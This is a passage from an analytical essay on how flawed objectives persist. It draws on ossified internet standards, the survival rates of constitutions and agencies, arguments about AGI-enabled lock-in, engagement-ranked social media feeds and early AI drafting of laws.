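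Even a small number of faulty devices can block a change. Very few network paths rejected TCP Fast Open, a method for starting connections faster, but that was enough to prevent its deployment. In 1981 the designers of IPv4 reserved a block of addresses for future use. The block holds about 268 million addresses, one-sixteenth of the total, and nobody has managed to make it usable despite the address shortage.

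The benefits system could ossify too. Suppose the data format has always allowed new categories of household, but the ministry has used only "settled" and "unsettled" for ten years. Programmers at the banks may have written software that treats everyone who isn't settled as unsettled. If the ministry then added "left without work", the banks' software could crash or put those people in the wrong group, even though the ministry had followed its own rules.

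*Applying Generate Random Extensions And Sustain Extensibility (GREASE) to TLS Extensibility* (Benjamin, 2020) describes a way to prevent this. It reserves a set of meaningless values, which a browser can add at random to the list of options it sends to a server. A correctly written server ignores them, but a faulty one fails immediately, when its programmers can still fix it easily, instead of years later when thousands of copies are in use.

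Thomson and Pauly consider GREASE useful but superficial, because it tests only whether software ignores unknown values, and it can't exercise every kind of change. They argue that the surest way to keep a mechanism working is to use it regularly. Email programs, for example, constantly receive messages with new kinds of headers (the labeled lines at the top), so adding another rarely causes trouble.

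Restoring a mechanism that has stopped working is possible but takes a lot of effort. Many servers for the domain name system, which translates website names into addresses, mishandled an extension to it. Other software worked around the fault for years. In 2019 operators and software makers removed the workaround on an agreed date, and most people lost access to the few sites whose servers still had the fault.

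### Four changes that went through

The year 2000 repair was the largest of the successful changes. The US Commerce Department estimated that it cost about $100 billion in the United States alone. Some countries that prepared much less also had few failures, so part of the spending may have been unnecessary. The repair shows that organizations will pay to fix a widespread flaw, but the fix may be temporary. Many programmers kept two-digit years and had programs read 00 to 19, for example, as 2000 to 2019, and some of those programs failed in January 2020.

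HTTPS, which encrypts traffic between a browser and a website, appeared in the mid-1990s, but in 2015 only 30 to 45 percent of pages opened in Google's Chrome browser used it. That year a nonprofit service called Let's Encrypt began issuing free certificates, the files that prove a website's identity, and in 2018 Chrome started marking every page without HTTPS as "Not secure". By 2020 the share had risen to between 95 and 99 percent, although someone studying HTTPS in 2010 might have counted it as a failure.

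SHA-1 is a method for reducing a file to a short fingerprint. Digital certificates relied on it, so an attacker who could create two files with the same fingerprint might be able to forge a certificate. Researchers found a serious weakness in 2005, when a stronger replacement, SHA-2, was already available. Certificate issuers stopped using SHA-1 for public websites at the start of 2016, and the main browsers rejected it during 2017. The payment company Worldpay still got an exception because thousands of its card terminals couldn't handle SHA-2. The US standards agency, NIST, has given federal agencies until the end of 2030 to stop using SHA-1 altogether.

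The move to post-quantum cryptography responds to a danger that hasn't arrived yet. A powerful enough quantum computer could break the methods that protect most internet traffic, and attackers can record encrypted messages now to read later. NIST published its first replacement standards in August 2024. That November it proposed discouraging the weaker of the common methods after 2030 and banning all the vulnerable ones after 2035. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre also set 2035 as the date for completing the move.

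Browsers and large hosting companies have moved fastest. By late October 2025, more than half of the human web traffic passing through Cloudflare, a company that delivers and protects websites, used post-quantum encryption, but certificates were further behind. Ossification also caused some connections to fail when Chrome turned on the new encryption in 2024. The browser's first message no longer fit in a single packet, and some servers' software couldn't read a message that arrived in two pieces, even though the standard had always allowed longer messages.

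### Who pays, who can insist and by when

Four factors help explain the difference between the two groups.

| Change | Do those who pay also gain? | Can it work alongside the old system? | Can a few actors force it? | Is there a fixed deadline? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPv6 | Little | Only if networks run both | No | No |
| RPKI | Little | Yes | In some countries | No |
| Securing SS7 | Little | Poorly | Only within each country | No |
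| Email checks | Partly | Yes | Yes, large mail providers | For bulk senders, since 2024 |
| Year 2000 repair | Yes | Mostly | No | Yes, set by the calendar |
| HTTPS | Partly | Yes | Yes, browser makers | Dates for browser warnings |
| Replacing SHA-1 in certificates | Little | Mostly | Yes, browser makers | Yes |
| Post-quantum cryptography | Partly | Yes | Yes, for web traffic | Yes, set by officials |

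No single factor was necessary in every case. Nobody could force the whole world to make the year 2000 repair, but self-interest and a fixed deadline were enough. Website owners gained little directly from replacing SHA-1, but browsers would have blocked visitors to their sites if they hadn't. Compatibility with existing systems helps but isn't enough, since networks could adopt RPKI one at a time and many still didn't.

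Eight well-known cases can't show how much each factor matters. Changes within a single case are better evidence, because the defect stays the same while something else changes. Email authentication improved sharply after two large providers insisted on it, and HTTPS spread quickly once browser makers pressured websites. Kentik's *China Rolls out the ROAs* reports that the share of China's routes with signed records rose from 4 percent in April 2026 to 81 percent by July, mainly because the national registry published records for the country's large internet providers. In all three cases, a few organizations achieved within a few years or less what general encouragement had not.

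SS7 comes closest to having none of the four advantages, and its users are still exposed 25 years after a remedy became available. A flaw in an AI-drafted standard could plausibly last for decades too, if companies in many countries had adopted the standard, the flaw's victims were scattered and no one had authority over all the users. But the cases don't support a prediction that it would last forever, since RPKI and email checks both made rapid progress after years of delay.

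National laws have one advantage over these standards, because a parliament can order a change that 74,000 independent networks would each have to choose to make. It could also set a deadline, though a later parliament could postpone it.

In another respect, flawed objectives may be harder to correct than technical defects. Hardly any engineers defend forged email or false routes, and tests can show whether a remedy works. People may disagree about whether an exit rate is the wrong objective, especially if it saves money, and those who agree it is may want different replacements. Browser makers could insist on HTTPS because they had a specific replacement, whereas a parliament with the power to force a change would first have to agree on a new definition.

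## How long institutions last and what ends them

Defects in email and phone signaling lasted for decades, but a few old standards are too small a sample to show how long institutions usually last. Researchers have studied much larger samples of national constitutions and government agencies, most of which had ended by the time of the count. This is evidence that flawed rules are not always permanent, although a flaw can outlive the institution that adopted it.

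### Constitutions, agencies and companies

Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2007), in *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions*, set out to record every constitution of every independent state from 1789 to 2006. They found 792. Countries had replaced 518 of them and suspended 82, and 192 were still in force. Allowing for those still in force, the average constitution lasted 17 years. Half were gone by age 18, and 19 percent reached 50. The average lifespan fell from 21 years before the First World War to 12 years after it.

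A constitution's risk of ending seems to fall as it gets older. According to the researchers' later book, quoted in I-CONnect's *Are Constitutions like Marriage?* (2009), the yearly risk falls from a peak of about 2.7 percent at age 15 to 2 percent at age 50. Those figures look too low, because if the risk never rose above 2.7 percent, at least 61 percent of constitutions would reach age 18, but only half do. The average yearly risk over the first 18 years must be nearer 4 percent.

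Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, counted 426 US government agencies created between 1946 and 1997 and found that 251 had ended by the close of 1997. Spread over about 6,500 agency-years, that is a risk of 3.9 percent a year. The standard view used to be that agencies almost never die. In 1976 the political scientist Herbert Kaufman compared the agencies of 1923 with those of 1973 and found that only 27 of 421 had disappeared. Lewis points out that this sample left out every agency created after 1923 and abolished before 1973, so it was biased toward durable ones.

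Companies disappear even faster. *The mortality of companies* (Daepp et al., 2015) found that about half of publicly traded North American companies disappear from the market within roughly a decade, often because another company buys them. A company's age made little difference to its risk of disappearing.

### When the name goes and the function stays

An agency can end while its work continues. Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995 but gave its remaining functions to a new Surface Transportation Board. Less commonly, most of an agency's functions end with it, as happened when Congress closed the Bureau of Mines the same year. Lewis accepts that the federal government rarely gives up a power once a law has granted it.

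Constitutions show the same pattern. The Dominican Republic adopted 29 constitutions after 1844, but according to Elkins and colleagues, its authoritarian pattern of rule changed little. Chile did the reverse, returning to democracy while keeping, with major amendments, the constitution that Augusto Pinochet's dictatorship commissioned in 1980. Drafters also keep a good deal of the old text's content when they replace a constitution. Across 92 features, a new constitution has a correlation of 0.53 with the one it replaces, compared with 0.98 between the versions before and after a year with amendments.

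The definition of a settled household is more like an agency's function than its name. If a new department inherited the definition from an abolished ministry, counting abolished agencies would understate how long the flaw lasted. Officials can also correct a flaw inside an institution that lasts for centuries, in which case the institution's age would overstate how long the flaw lasted. None of these studies tracks a single flawed provision from adoption to removal, so their rates are only a rough guide to how long one would last.

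### War, money, rivals and lost faith

War is the clearest danger to institutions. Lewis estimates that an agency's yearly risk of ending was about two and a half times as high in wartime, when presidents reorganize the government to fight. Coups and defeat in war shortened the lives of constitutions, though more than half survived even major shocks.

Lack of money can also end an institution. The Articles of Confederation, the first constitution of the United States, gave the national government no power to tax, and the founders replaced them partly for that reason. The evidence from agencies is weaker, since unemployment, which puts pressure on public spending, was only slightly linked to their termination.

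Other institutions end because of rivals or because people stop believing in them. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) gives examples of both. Japan had almost completely suppressed guns while it was isolated, but it rearmed after an American fleet arrived in 1853. The paper also cites the economist Bryan Caplan, who argues that Soviet party members lost faith in communism because people in freer countries were obviously richer and happier.

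Changes in party control also affect how long agencies last. In Lewis's data, an agency's risk of being abolished was about 67 percent higher under a president from a different party than the one who was in office when it began. The risk more than tripled when one party had controlled both Congress and the presidency at the agency's creation and the other party now controlled both. Party control matters because a new agency usually has opponents who remember losing the fight over it. But in the benefits case, the definition of a settled household had no opponents when parliament passed it, and two changes of minister made no difference.

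Some institutions last because people can change them. Elkins and colleagues estimate that a constitution has a 70 percent chance of reaching age 50 if it is easy to amend, compared with 13 percent if it is difficult to amend. The Local reports that Ginsburg and Melton credited flexibility for the survival of Norway's constitution, which had lasted 200 years when they studied it. Long survival can therefore be a sign that an institution corrects its mistakes.

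### Changes too slow to look like an ending

Counting how many institutions begin and end misses gradual change. The social scientists Wolfgang Streeck, Kathleen Thelen and James Mahoney describe several ways an institution can become something quite different without collapsing. Mahoney and Thelen's *Explaining Institutional Change* (2010) distinguishes four types of gradual change.

| Type | What happens | In the benefits case |
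|---|---|---|
| Displacement | New rules replace old ones | Parliament swaps the exit rate for a count of people in work |
| Layering | Lawmakers add new rules beside the old ones | The minister sets up an emergency fund |
| Drift | Circumstances change and the rules don't, so their effects change | Jobs become scarce, and the same target makes more people give up |
| Conversion | People turn old rules to a new purpose | Caseworkers use the list of settled households to find people who need help |

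These changes don't always improve matters. Drift can make a flaw worse even when nobody changes the text, and layering can reduce the pressure to fix the flaw itself, as the emergency fund does.

Mahoney and Thelen expect conversion where officials have a lot of discretion in applying a rule and opponents have little power to block change. They expect layering where officials have little discretion and opponents can block a replacement. Software that applies a definition exactly as written leaves caseworkers little discretion. If the banks and agencies that use the definition can also block its repeal, governments will probably keep adding funds and exemptions around the flaw instead of fixing it.

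### Harm that continues after repeal

Some economists argue that institutions affect people for centuries after they end. The best-known case is the mita, under which Spain forced communities in Peru and Bolivia to send a seventh of their adult men to work in silver and mercury mines from 1573 to 1812. Melissa Dell (2010) compared districts on either side of the mita's old boundary and found that modern households inside it consumed about 25 percent less. Nico Voigtländer and Hans-Joachim Voth (2012) reported that German towns whose people had massacred Jews during the Black Death were more violently antisemitic in the 1920s and 1930s.

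Morgan Kelly, an economist at University College Dublin, has argued for several years that many findings of this kind may be statistical accidents, because neighboring places resemble each other. If each town is much like the next, a researcher with data on 250 towns has far fewer than 250 independent pieces of evidence. Conley and Kelly (2024), in *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, demonstrate this by generating two unrelated sets of random values for 250 imaginary towns, each varying smoothly across a map, and testing for a link between them. A test that ignored the resemblance between neighbors found a "significant" link 38 percent of the time, instead of the expected 5 percent or so. For estimating an average, the 250 towns provided only as much information as about 12 independent ones.

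Broad geographic trends add to the problem. Many things differ between northern and southern Italy, for example, so almost any two variables measured across the country will appear related.

Conley and Kelly re-ran one leading regression from each of 30 published studies, adding controls for location and allowing more strictly for similarities between neighboring places. Only two results remained significant at the usual 5 percent level. For the mita, the p-value (the chance of seeing a link at least this strong if no real one existed) rose from 0.001 to 0.19, and for the German towns it rose from 0.012 to 0.07. A study of the Spanish Inquisition remained significant, with a p-value of 0.03. Their method is cautious and can miss real effects, and they stress that a failed test doesn't show that an effect is absent, since the data may be too weak to tell.

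Voth, who worked on two of the 30 studies, had already answered earlier versions of the critique in *Persistence* (2020). He conceded that researchers in the field sometimes misattribute causes or search for significant results, but questioned whether the critiques were valid and concluded that persistence is real. The two sides have since moved closer on method. In *Testing and Correcting for Spatial Unit Roots in Regression Analysis*, Becker, Boll and Voth (2026) accept that extreme forms of spatial correlation can produce spurious results, and provide software to detect and correct for such correlation. It is not yet clear how many of the famous findings will hold up after these corrections.

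The Spanish authorities abolished the mita, so it isn't an example of lock-in. If Dell is right, though, it shows that harm can continue long after a rule is gone. Similarly, repealing the definition in year thirty wouldn't give a claimant back the home they lost in year six.

### The arithmetic of permanence

If an institution has the same chance h of ending every year, its chance of surviving t years is

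S(t) = (1 − h)^t

| Yearly chance of ending | Survives 30 years | Survives 100 years | Survives 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 29% | 1.7% | About 2 in a billion billion |
| 2% | 55% | 13% | About 2 in a billion |
| 0.1% | 97% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.01% | 99.7% | 99% | 90% |

Agencies and young constitutions are close to the first row. If a country has 100 entrenched flaws and each has a 2 percent chance of ending in any year, about 55 will remain after thirty years and 13 after a century. That is bad for the people they affect, but almost certainly none will last a millennium.

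An institution that faces the same risk of ending every year, however small, will eventually end. To have any chance of lasting forever, its yearly risk must fall toward zero fast enough that the risks for all years add up to a finite number. If the risk starts at 2 percent and each year's risk is 0.98 times the last, the sum is 1 and the institution has about a 37 percent chance of never ending. If the risk falls to 0.1 percent and stays there, the institution will still end eventually.

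A few cases can last far longer than the average rate suggests. Suppose 99 of the 100 flaws have a yearly risk of 2 percent and one has a risk of 0.01 percent. The average is still about 2 percent, but a flaw picked at random has a 0.9 percent chance of lasting a thousand years, about five million times the figure in the table. Given the historical rates, any particular flaw is therefore unlikely to be permanent, but a rare exception is still possible. A similar mix of risks could also explain why older constitutions seem safer, since the fragile ones have already gone.

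### How AI could remove the usual causes

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI able to do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a person, could bring an institution's yearly risk of ending close to zero. They say this is possible but discuss little about how likely it is. They think that if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set up an institution and gave it the means to defend itself, it could pursue its goals for millions of years and perhaps trillions.

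The argument starts from the problem that people reinterpret old texts and can't ask the writers what they meant. An institution could instead store an AI system that understood its goals in detail and consult it about new cases. Keeping several copies would protect the system from damage. If five copies each had an independent 1 percent chance of corruption, the chance that most would be corrupt would be about one in 100,000, and more copies would lower it further.

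An institution also needs loyal staff, but officials and soldiers have aims of their own, and they retire and die. AI systems could replace them if developers managed to give those systems the institution's goals, and the institution could keep checking the systems against the stored original. Finnveden and colleagues are less sure that this would work, since nobody yet knows how to give AI systems goals reliably or rule out every source of drift.

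Finally, outside threats could disappear. A world government would face no foreign invaders, and a loyal automated army would make revolt hopeless. Once people had invented everything that could be invented, no new technology would upset the balance of power.

William MacAskill extends the case in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). Rulers might live indefinitely, design the values of the next generation or fix their own beliefs so that no evidence could change them. They wouldn't need all of these abilities at the start. A government secure for ten years could use that time to secure the next twenty, and then the next forty, which MacAskill calls "lock-in escape velocity". If each stage were twice as long as the last and had a 90 percent chance of success, the government would have about a 48 percent chance of completing the seven stages needed to pass a thousand years. If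 it instead faced a constant 2 percent risk of ending each year, its chance of lasting a thousand years would be about two in a billion.

These mechanisms have to work together, because any cause that remains can still end the institution. Suppose four separate causes each carry a yearly risk of about 0.5 percent, for a total of about 2 percent. Removing three raises the chance of surviving a century from 13 to 61 percent, but the chance of surviving a millennium is still under 1 percent. Aging may be a smaller cause than it seems. Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg suggesting that the average dictator would rule for only four more years if nobody aged.

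### When nobody is trying to preserve the flaw

Most of these mechanisms work only if someone wants to preserve something. MacAskill describes rulers protecting their power, believers protecting a creed and countries enforcing a treaty. No one would use methods such as a loyal army or stored copies of an AI system to preserve the exit rate.

Finnveden and colleagues suggest that the world's values could settle by default if technology stopped advancing, people stopped dying of old age, and anyone could easily give AI systems any goal without putting those systems at a disadvantage. But stable values don't imply stable rules. A flawed objective is by definition one that its adopters would reject if they saw its effects, so a society whose values never changed would have a standing reason to correct it. For example, an AI system that kept an accurate record of what parliament wanted from the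 benefits law would provide good evidence against the definition of a settled household.

The danger is greater if a flaw is part of something people want to preserve. Suppose several countries sign a permanent treaty on support for migrant workers, have AI systems enforce it, and copy the definition of a settled household into an annex. Nobody cares about the annex, but the systems that protect the treaty protect the annex too. Error correction would keep the definition exactly as drafted. Consulting a stored copy of the original AI system would help only if that system had understood what the definition was for. If it had misunderstood from the start, checking with it would only confirm the mistake.

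In a more stable world, where wars, crises and inventions were all rare, there would also be fewer accidental repairs, in which a government drops a bad rule while replacing the whole system around it. Such repairs are the most likely way for a flaw that nobody has noticed to be removed. However, MacAskill expects a burst of technological change first, with many of the relevant inventions arriving within years or decades of AGI. The definitions in a benefits law from the 2020s would have to survive that period unchanged before the later stability could preserve them.

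## Social media feeds ranked for engagement

Social media feeds are more like the benefits software than constitutions or phone standards are, because they use machine learning to pursue a proxy. The proxy is engagement, which includes clicks, replies, viewing time and other signs that a post held someone's attention. Companies use it because they can't easily measure whether people are glad they saw a post. Critics have objected to engagement ranking for years, so feeds are a test of whether people correct an automated system's objective once its effects are widely known.

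### How a feed ranks posts

When someone opens an app such as TikTok or Instagram, software gathers a set of candidate posts and predicts how that person would respond to each one. It multiplies each prediction by a weight that the company has chosen, adds up the results and puts the posts with the highest scores first. A simple version of the formula is

score = w_c × P(click) + w_r × P(reply) + w_t × E(seconds viewed)

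where P is a predicted probability, E is a predicted average and the w terms are the weights.

In the invented example below, a click has a weight of 1 and each second of viewing has a weight of 0.005.

| | Guide to repairing a bicycle | Insult aimed at a politician |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a click | 10% | 8% |
| Chance of a reply | 1% | 5% |
| Expected viewing time | 40 seconds | 20 seconds |
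| Score if a reply has a weight of 2 | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| Score if a reply has a weight of 5 | 0.35 | 0.43 |

The repair guide ranks first if the reply weight is below 3, and the insult does if it is above 3. The score doesn't include whether the reader would have preferred to see the guide.

Real ranking formulas have more terms. In April 2023, Twitter's algorithm predicted ten kinds of engagement, including lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes, according to *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023). The code Twitter published that spring gave a like a weight of 0.5 and a reply 13.5. It also gave large negative weights to signs of displeasure, such as reporting a tweet, so the company was not simply maximizing all activity.

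### What users say they want

Milli and colleagues tested how well Twitter's formula matched users' wishes. In February 2023 they recruited 806 users and collected the first ten tweets the algorithm had picked for each, along with the ten most recent tweets from accounts they followed. The users then rated all the tweets in random order.

The algorithm's picks expressed more anger than the recent tweets (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility toward the reader's political opponents (by 0.24). By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one. When asked whether they wanted to see tweets like each one, participants rated the algorithm's political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower than the recent political tweets, but they rated its tweets overall 0.06 higher than the recent tweets.

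Engagement was therefore a tolerable proxy for most tweets but a poor one for political ones. Twitter would have had trouble seeing this in its usage figures, because people in its own tests spent more time on the site with the algorithm than without it.

Survey answers are an imperfect guide too. Milli and colleagues simulated a feed that showed each person the ten tweets they had rated highest. It contained less anger and hostility, but almost all the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before, and the simulated feed included fewer tweets from political opponents. The researchers had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, though, and a company could choose from far more.

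### Whether feeds make people more hostile

Critics also blame feeds for *affective polarization*, hostility toward supporters of the other party. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that users dislike some of what they see.

The largest experiments took place around the 2020 US election, when Meta worked with academics to change the Facebook and Instagram feeds of tens of thousands of consenting users. In one experiment, people given a chronological feed for three months spent much less time on the apps, but their political attitudes didn't measurably change. Other experiments limited reshared posts, showed fewer posts from like-minded sources or removed political ads, and none had a detectable effect on polarization.

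These null results are limited because Meta was using emergency measures against misinformation during part of the study, so its standard feed may have been less harmful than usual. A chronological feed is also a crude alternative, because it removes the ranking but not hostile posts.

*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment that changed people's exposure to hostile political posts on X, formerly Twitter. The researchers used a language model to check political posts for eight kinds of partisan hostility and antidemocratic attitudes. A browser extension then moved the worst posts down in some people's feeds and added more of them to other people's. The experiment lasted ten days in the summer of 2024, including three days without any changes, and 1,256 people completed it.

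Compared with a control group, people who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer toward the other party on a 100-degree scale, and people who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues equate each change to about three years of the long-term trend in the United States. Both results only just reached statistical significance, and the true effects could be close to zero or about twice as large. Likes, reposts and time spent on X did not change significantly, although the study was too small to rule out modest changes.

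*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), a longer trial, found a similar effect. For the trial, 17,095 people installed an extension that worked on Facebook, Reddit and X for up to six months around the 2024 election. The researchers analyzed the 9,386 who kept it for at least a week and completed at least one survey. Some saw their normal feeds, and the rest saw one of five alternatives. One alternative ranked posts with qualities such as curiosity and compassion higher and posts with insults and outrage lower. Another added news from a range of credible sources.

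On average, the five alternatives narrowed the gap between people's feelings toward their own party and the other party by 1.5 degrees. They had no detectable effect on well-being, knowledge of the news, empathy for political opponents or support for political violence. People also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, mainly in the group that got extra news and the group that saw posts contradicting political stereotypes.

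Stray and colleagues expect the effects would be larger if a company changed everyone's feed, because the extension didn't work on phones, where people do most of their scrolling, and creators had no reason to change what they posted for a few thousand participants. Both reasons are plausible, but no experiment has tested them. Another recent study switched X users between the algorithmic and chronological feeds and found some effects on political opinions but none on affective polarization.

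Together, the experiments suggest that engagement ranking does some harm to political attitudes and that better ranking would undo a little of it. They provide much weaker evidence that feeds are a main cause of political hostility.

### Users who would rather the app didn't exist

People can delete an app whose feed serves them badly. In *Product market traps in social media*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) studied why many don't. They asked more than 1,000 US college students how much they would have to be paid to give up TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. The students had a reason to answer honestly because some of them would later receive real offers.

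TikTok users wanted to be paid an average of $55 to quit alone, and Instagram users wanted $47. But the average TikTok user was willing to pay $24, and the average Instagram user $6, for a deal in which every participant at their university would quit together.

The average TikTok user is $24 worse off on a campus where everyone uses the app than on a campus without it, and a further $55 worse off if they are the only one to quit. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap. Among Instagram users who would prefer a world without the app, 76 percent said they stay mainly because they fear missing out.

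A shared standard keeps its users only because it is more useful when others have it. An app of this kind also makes life worse for people who don't use it, so a company can gain users by making it more unpleasant to be left out.

The dollar figures make the results for TikTok look clearer than they are. About 60 percent of TikTok users put a negative value on having it on campus, but only 33 percent said they would prefer a world without it. College students may also worry more about missing out than older adults do. Some of the researchers founded a company that organizes group breaks from social media, so they have a commercial interest in the idea.

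The experiment also didn't measure students' views on ranking. Some who wished Instagram didn't exist might be happy with a different feed, and others might dislike any version of it. But the experiment does show that continued use is poor evidence of satisfaction, so a company can't assume that users approve of its feed just because they keep opening the app.

### Formulas that changed

Platforms have changed their formulas many times. In 2012 YouTube began ranking recommendations by how long people watched instead of how often they clicked, because counting clicks had rewarded misleading titles and thumbnails. Views immediately fell by about 20 percent, but YouTube kept the change. It later surveyed viewers on whether a video had been worth their time, and trained a model to predict the answers of people who hadn't taken the survey.

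In January 2018 Facebook announced that it would favor posts that started conversations between friends and family, which it said were better for people's well-being than passive scrolling. The new formula gave far more weight to comments and reshares. Documents that former employee Frances Haugen leaked in 2021 showed that Facebook staff thought the change was rewarding outrage. One political party in Poland had told the company that, because of the new formula, negative posts had grown from half of its posts to 80 percent.

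The 2018 formula is a good example of a flawed objective, because the company's staff found that it was working against the aim the company had announced. Engagement ranking as a whole is harder to classify, because many users would object to what it shows them, but the company chooses the formula and its shareholders may be content with the effects.

Facebook took about three years to correct part of the problem. In 2017 its formula began counting an emoji reaction, including the angry face, as five likes. The company later reduced this weight in stages, and in September 2020 it stopped counting angry reactions altogether. According to the leaked documents, users then saw less misinformation and were just as active as before.

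Feeds are not entrenched in the way the benefits definition is, because a company can change a ranking weight in an afternoon, test it on 1 percent of its users and reverse it a week later. Stray and colleagues even reordered three companies' feeds without access to the companies' code.

However, most of these changes replaced one measure of engagement with another, or adjusted the mix. YouTube moved from clicks to minutes watched, and Facebook moved from time spent to comments. The surveys are a partial exception, but as Milli and colleagues note, platforms rarely know what users say they want, so engagement remains the main target. Any one formula may last only a few years, but platforms have used engagement proxies since the first ranked feeds.

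### Why the family of proxies survives

Companies rank feeds by engagement partly because they have far more data on behavior than on satisfaction. Every scroll and pause produces data, whereas few people answer surveys. Language models may reduce this problem, since they can judge a post by its content, as they did in the reranking experiments.

Money is a stronger reason. Meta's revenue was $201 billion in 2025 (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*), and nearly all of it came from advertising. Meta can show people more ads when they spend more time in the app. Competition adds pressure, because people who get bored with one feed can open another. After TikTok became popular, Instagram and YouTube introduced similar feeds of short videos.

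Better ranking may reduce the time people spend on a platform by less than companies fear. In Stray and colleagues' trial, the alternative feeds reduced time on Facebook by 0.37 minutes a day and time on Reddit by 0.2 minutes, but increased time on X by 0.32 minutes. If Facebook lost 0.37 minutes a day from each of two billion users, the total would be about 12 million hours a day. Facebook has accepted a larger loss before. In early 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, said that changes such as showing fewer viral videos had reduced use by about 50 million hours a day. The loss could be greater on phones, though, and a company has little reason to accept even a small one if most of the benefit goes to society at large.

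Creators who earn a living from videos would also resist some changes, because they have learned what the current formula rewards and a new one could suddenly cut their income. They have less power to stop a change than the banks in the benefits case, because the platform doesn't need their consent. They also adapt quickly, as the Polish party did, so they may do more to make a new measure less reliable than to preserve an old one.

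The main obstacle is therefore that the people who would pay for a correction are not the ones who would gain from it. Complexity matters much less. Executives understand the system and can change it whenever they want, so their authority over it is real, not just nominal. This case supports step five of the argument, in which the people in charge don't correct a flaw, but their reason is an ordinary commercial one that existed long before AI.

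A benefits ministry could have a similar motive, since it saves money whenever a claimant gives up. If it did, someone outside the ministry would have to make the existing system more expensive to keep, even after the flaw had been found and made cheap to fix.

### Courts and regulators

Courts and regulators began to do this to social media companies in 2026. In March a Los Angeles jury held Meta and Google's YouTube responsible for damage to the mental health of a young woman who says she got hooked on their apps in childhood. A judge refused to overturn the $6 million verdict, as Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict* reports. Meta appealed in July, according to Associated Press' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026).

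Meta agreed in August to pay $17 billion, about one month of its 2025 revenue, to settle claims by 47 US states that it had deliberately made its apps addictive for children. Under the proposed settlement, Meta would cap the time children can spend on Facebook and Instagram each day, stop sending them notifications during school hours and limit features such as like counts. Ortutay reports that the settlement also includes stronger controls on harmful content. These measures would restrict how long children use the feed and some of what they see, but leave engagement ranking in place.

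Under its September settlement with Alabama, TikTok will pay at least $100 million and end the personalized "For You" feed for teenagers in the state, according to *Alabama teens getting their own version of TikTok under sweeping $100M deal* (Mallon, 2026). Adults will keep the feed, and so will teenagers elsewhere unless other governments obtain similar terms.

The European Union has directly challenged the use of viewing time as a proxy for what users want. Its Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks their systems create, and to offer a feed that doesn't use personal profiles. On November 6, 2026, the European Commission, which enforces the law, reached a preliminary finding that TikTok's "For You" feed breaks it by leading people into "rabbit holes" of similar videos about subjects such as sadness and body image. The Commission wants TikTok to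 stop using viewing time to recommend videos and to give more weight to what users explicitly say they want (Chan, 2026, *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*). TikTok calls the findings "fundamentally inaccurate". It can respond before the Commission makes a final decision, which could bring a fine of up to 6 percent of the company's annual revenue.

Officials said the case against TikTok was the first time that EU regulators had directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommendations and, as far as they knew, the first such enforcement action anywhere. The investigation had by then taken more than two years. Officials had obtained internal documents and analyzed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists and other experts. *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* (Martin, 2026) quotes one official as saying that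 they "didn't really need access to the exact algorithm". Outsiders can therefore find this kind of flaw without reading the code, if the law gives them access to records and they have time to study them.

TikTok had identified some of the same risks in its own assessments. It had introduced ways to vary the feed and a "not interested" button, but the Commission concluded that they did not work well enough. As with the emergency fund in the benefits case, the company had added remedies without replacing the objective.

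In September the Commission also proposed a KIDS Act, which would bar platforms from relying *solely* on engagement to recommend content to children. That wording may be too weak. A platform that gave survey answers 1 percent of the weight in its formula and engagement 99 percent would no longer rely solely on engagement, but most posts would stay in the same order. The demand that TikTok stop using viewing time is stricter, although TikTok could give more weight to likes and comments instead, unless the final decision covers those too.

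## AI drafting of laws, regulations and official policy

Governments publish their laws but seldom reveal how officials drafted them, so nobody has a reliable figure for how much official text AI now writes. Most of what we know comes from surveys and a few cases in which someone disclosed the details.

### From a water-meter law to routine use

In 2023 Porto Alegre's council passed one of the first known AI-generated ordinances, a minor measure that stopped the city from charging residents to replace stolen water meters. In April 2025 the United Arab Emirates announced a far more ambitious plan for a new Regulatory Intelligence Office, which would link the country's laws to court rulings and public services, use AI to suggest regular updates, and speed up lawmaking by as much as 70 percent. If the system worked as described, it might find flaws sooner, but it would also produce more law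 for people to check.

Elsewhere, officials mostly use AI informally. More than 40 percent of public employees in the United States used AI tools at work in 2025, up from 28 percent in the second quarter of 2024, according to survey figures in Transformer's *Rewrite this as a new ordinance* (2026). Much of that work is unrelated to lawmaking. OPB's *Washington city officials are using ChatGPT for government work* (2025) describes mostly mundane chat logs from cities in Washington state. Staff debugged code and softened the tone of letters, though some also had ChatGPT summarize court cases and write scoring tables for contracts.

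Researchers can also estimate AI use from published text by looking for sudden increases in words that language models favor. Weixin Liang and colleagues used this method in *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (2025) and attributed nearly 14 percent of the text in United Nations press releases to AI by late 2024. The method estimates a share for a whole collection of documents and can't show which ones AI wrote or how carefully anyone checked them. Press releases are also a poor guide to AI use in laws because they have no legal force.

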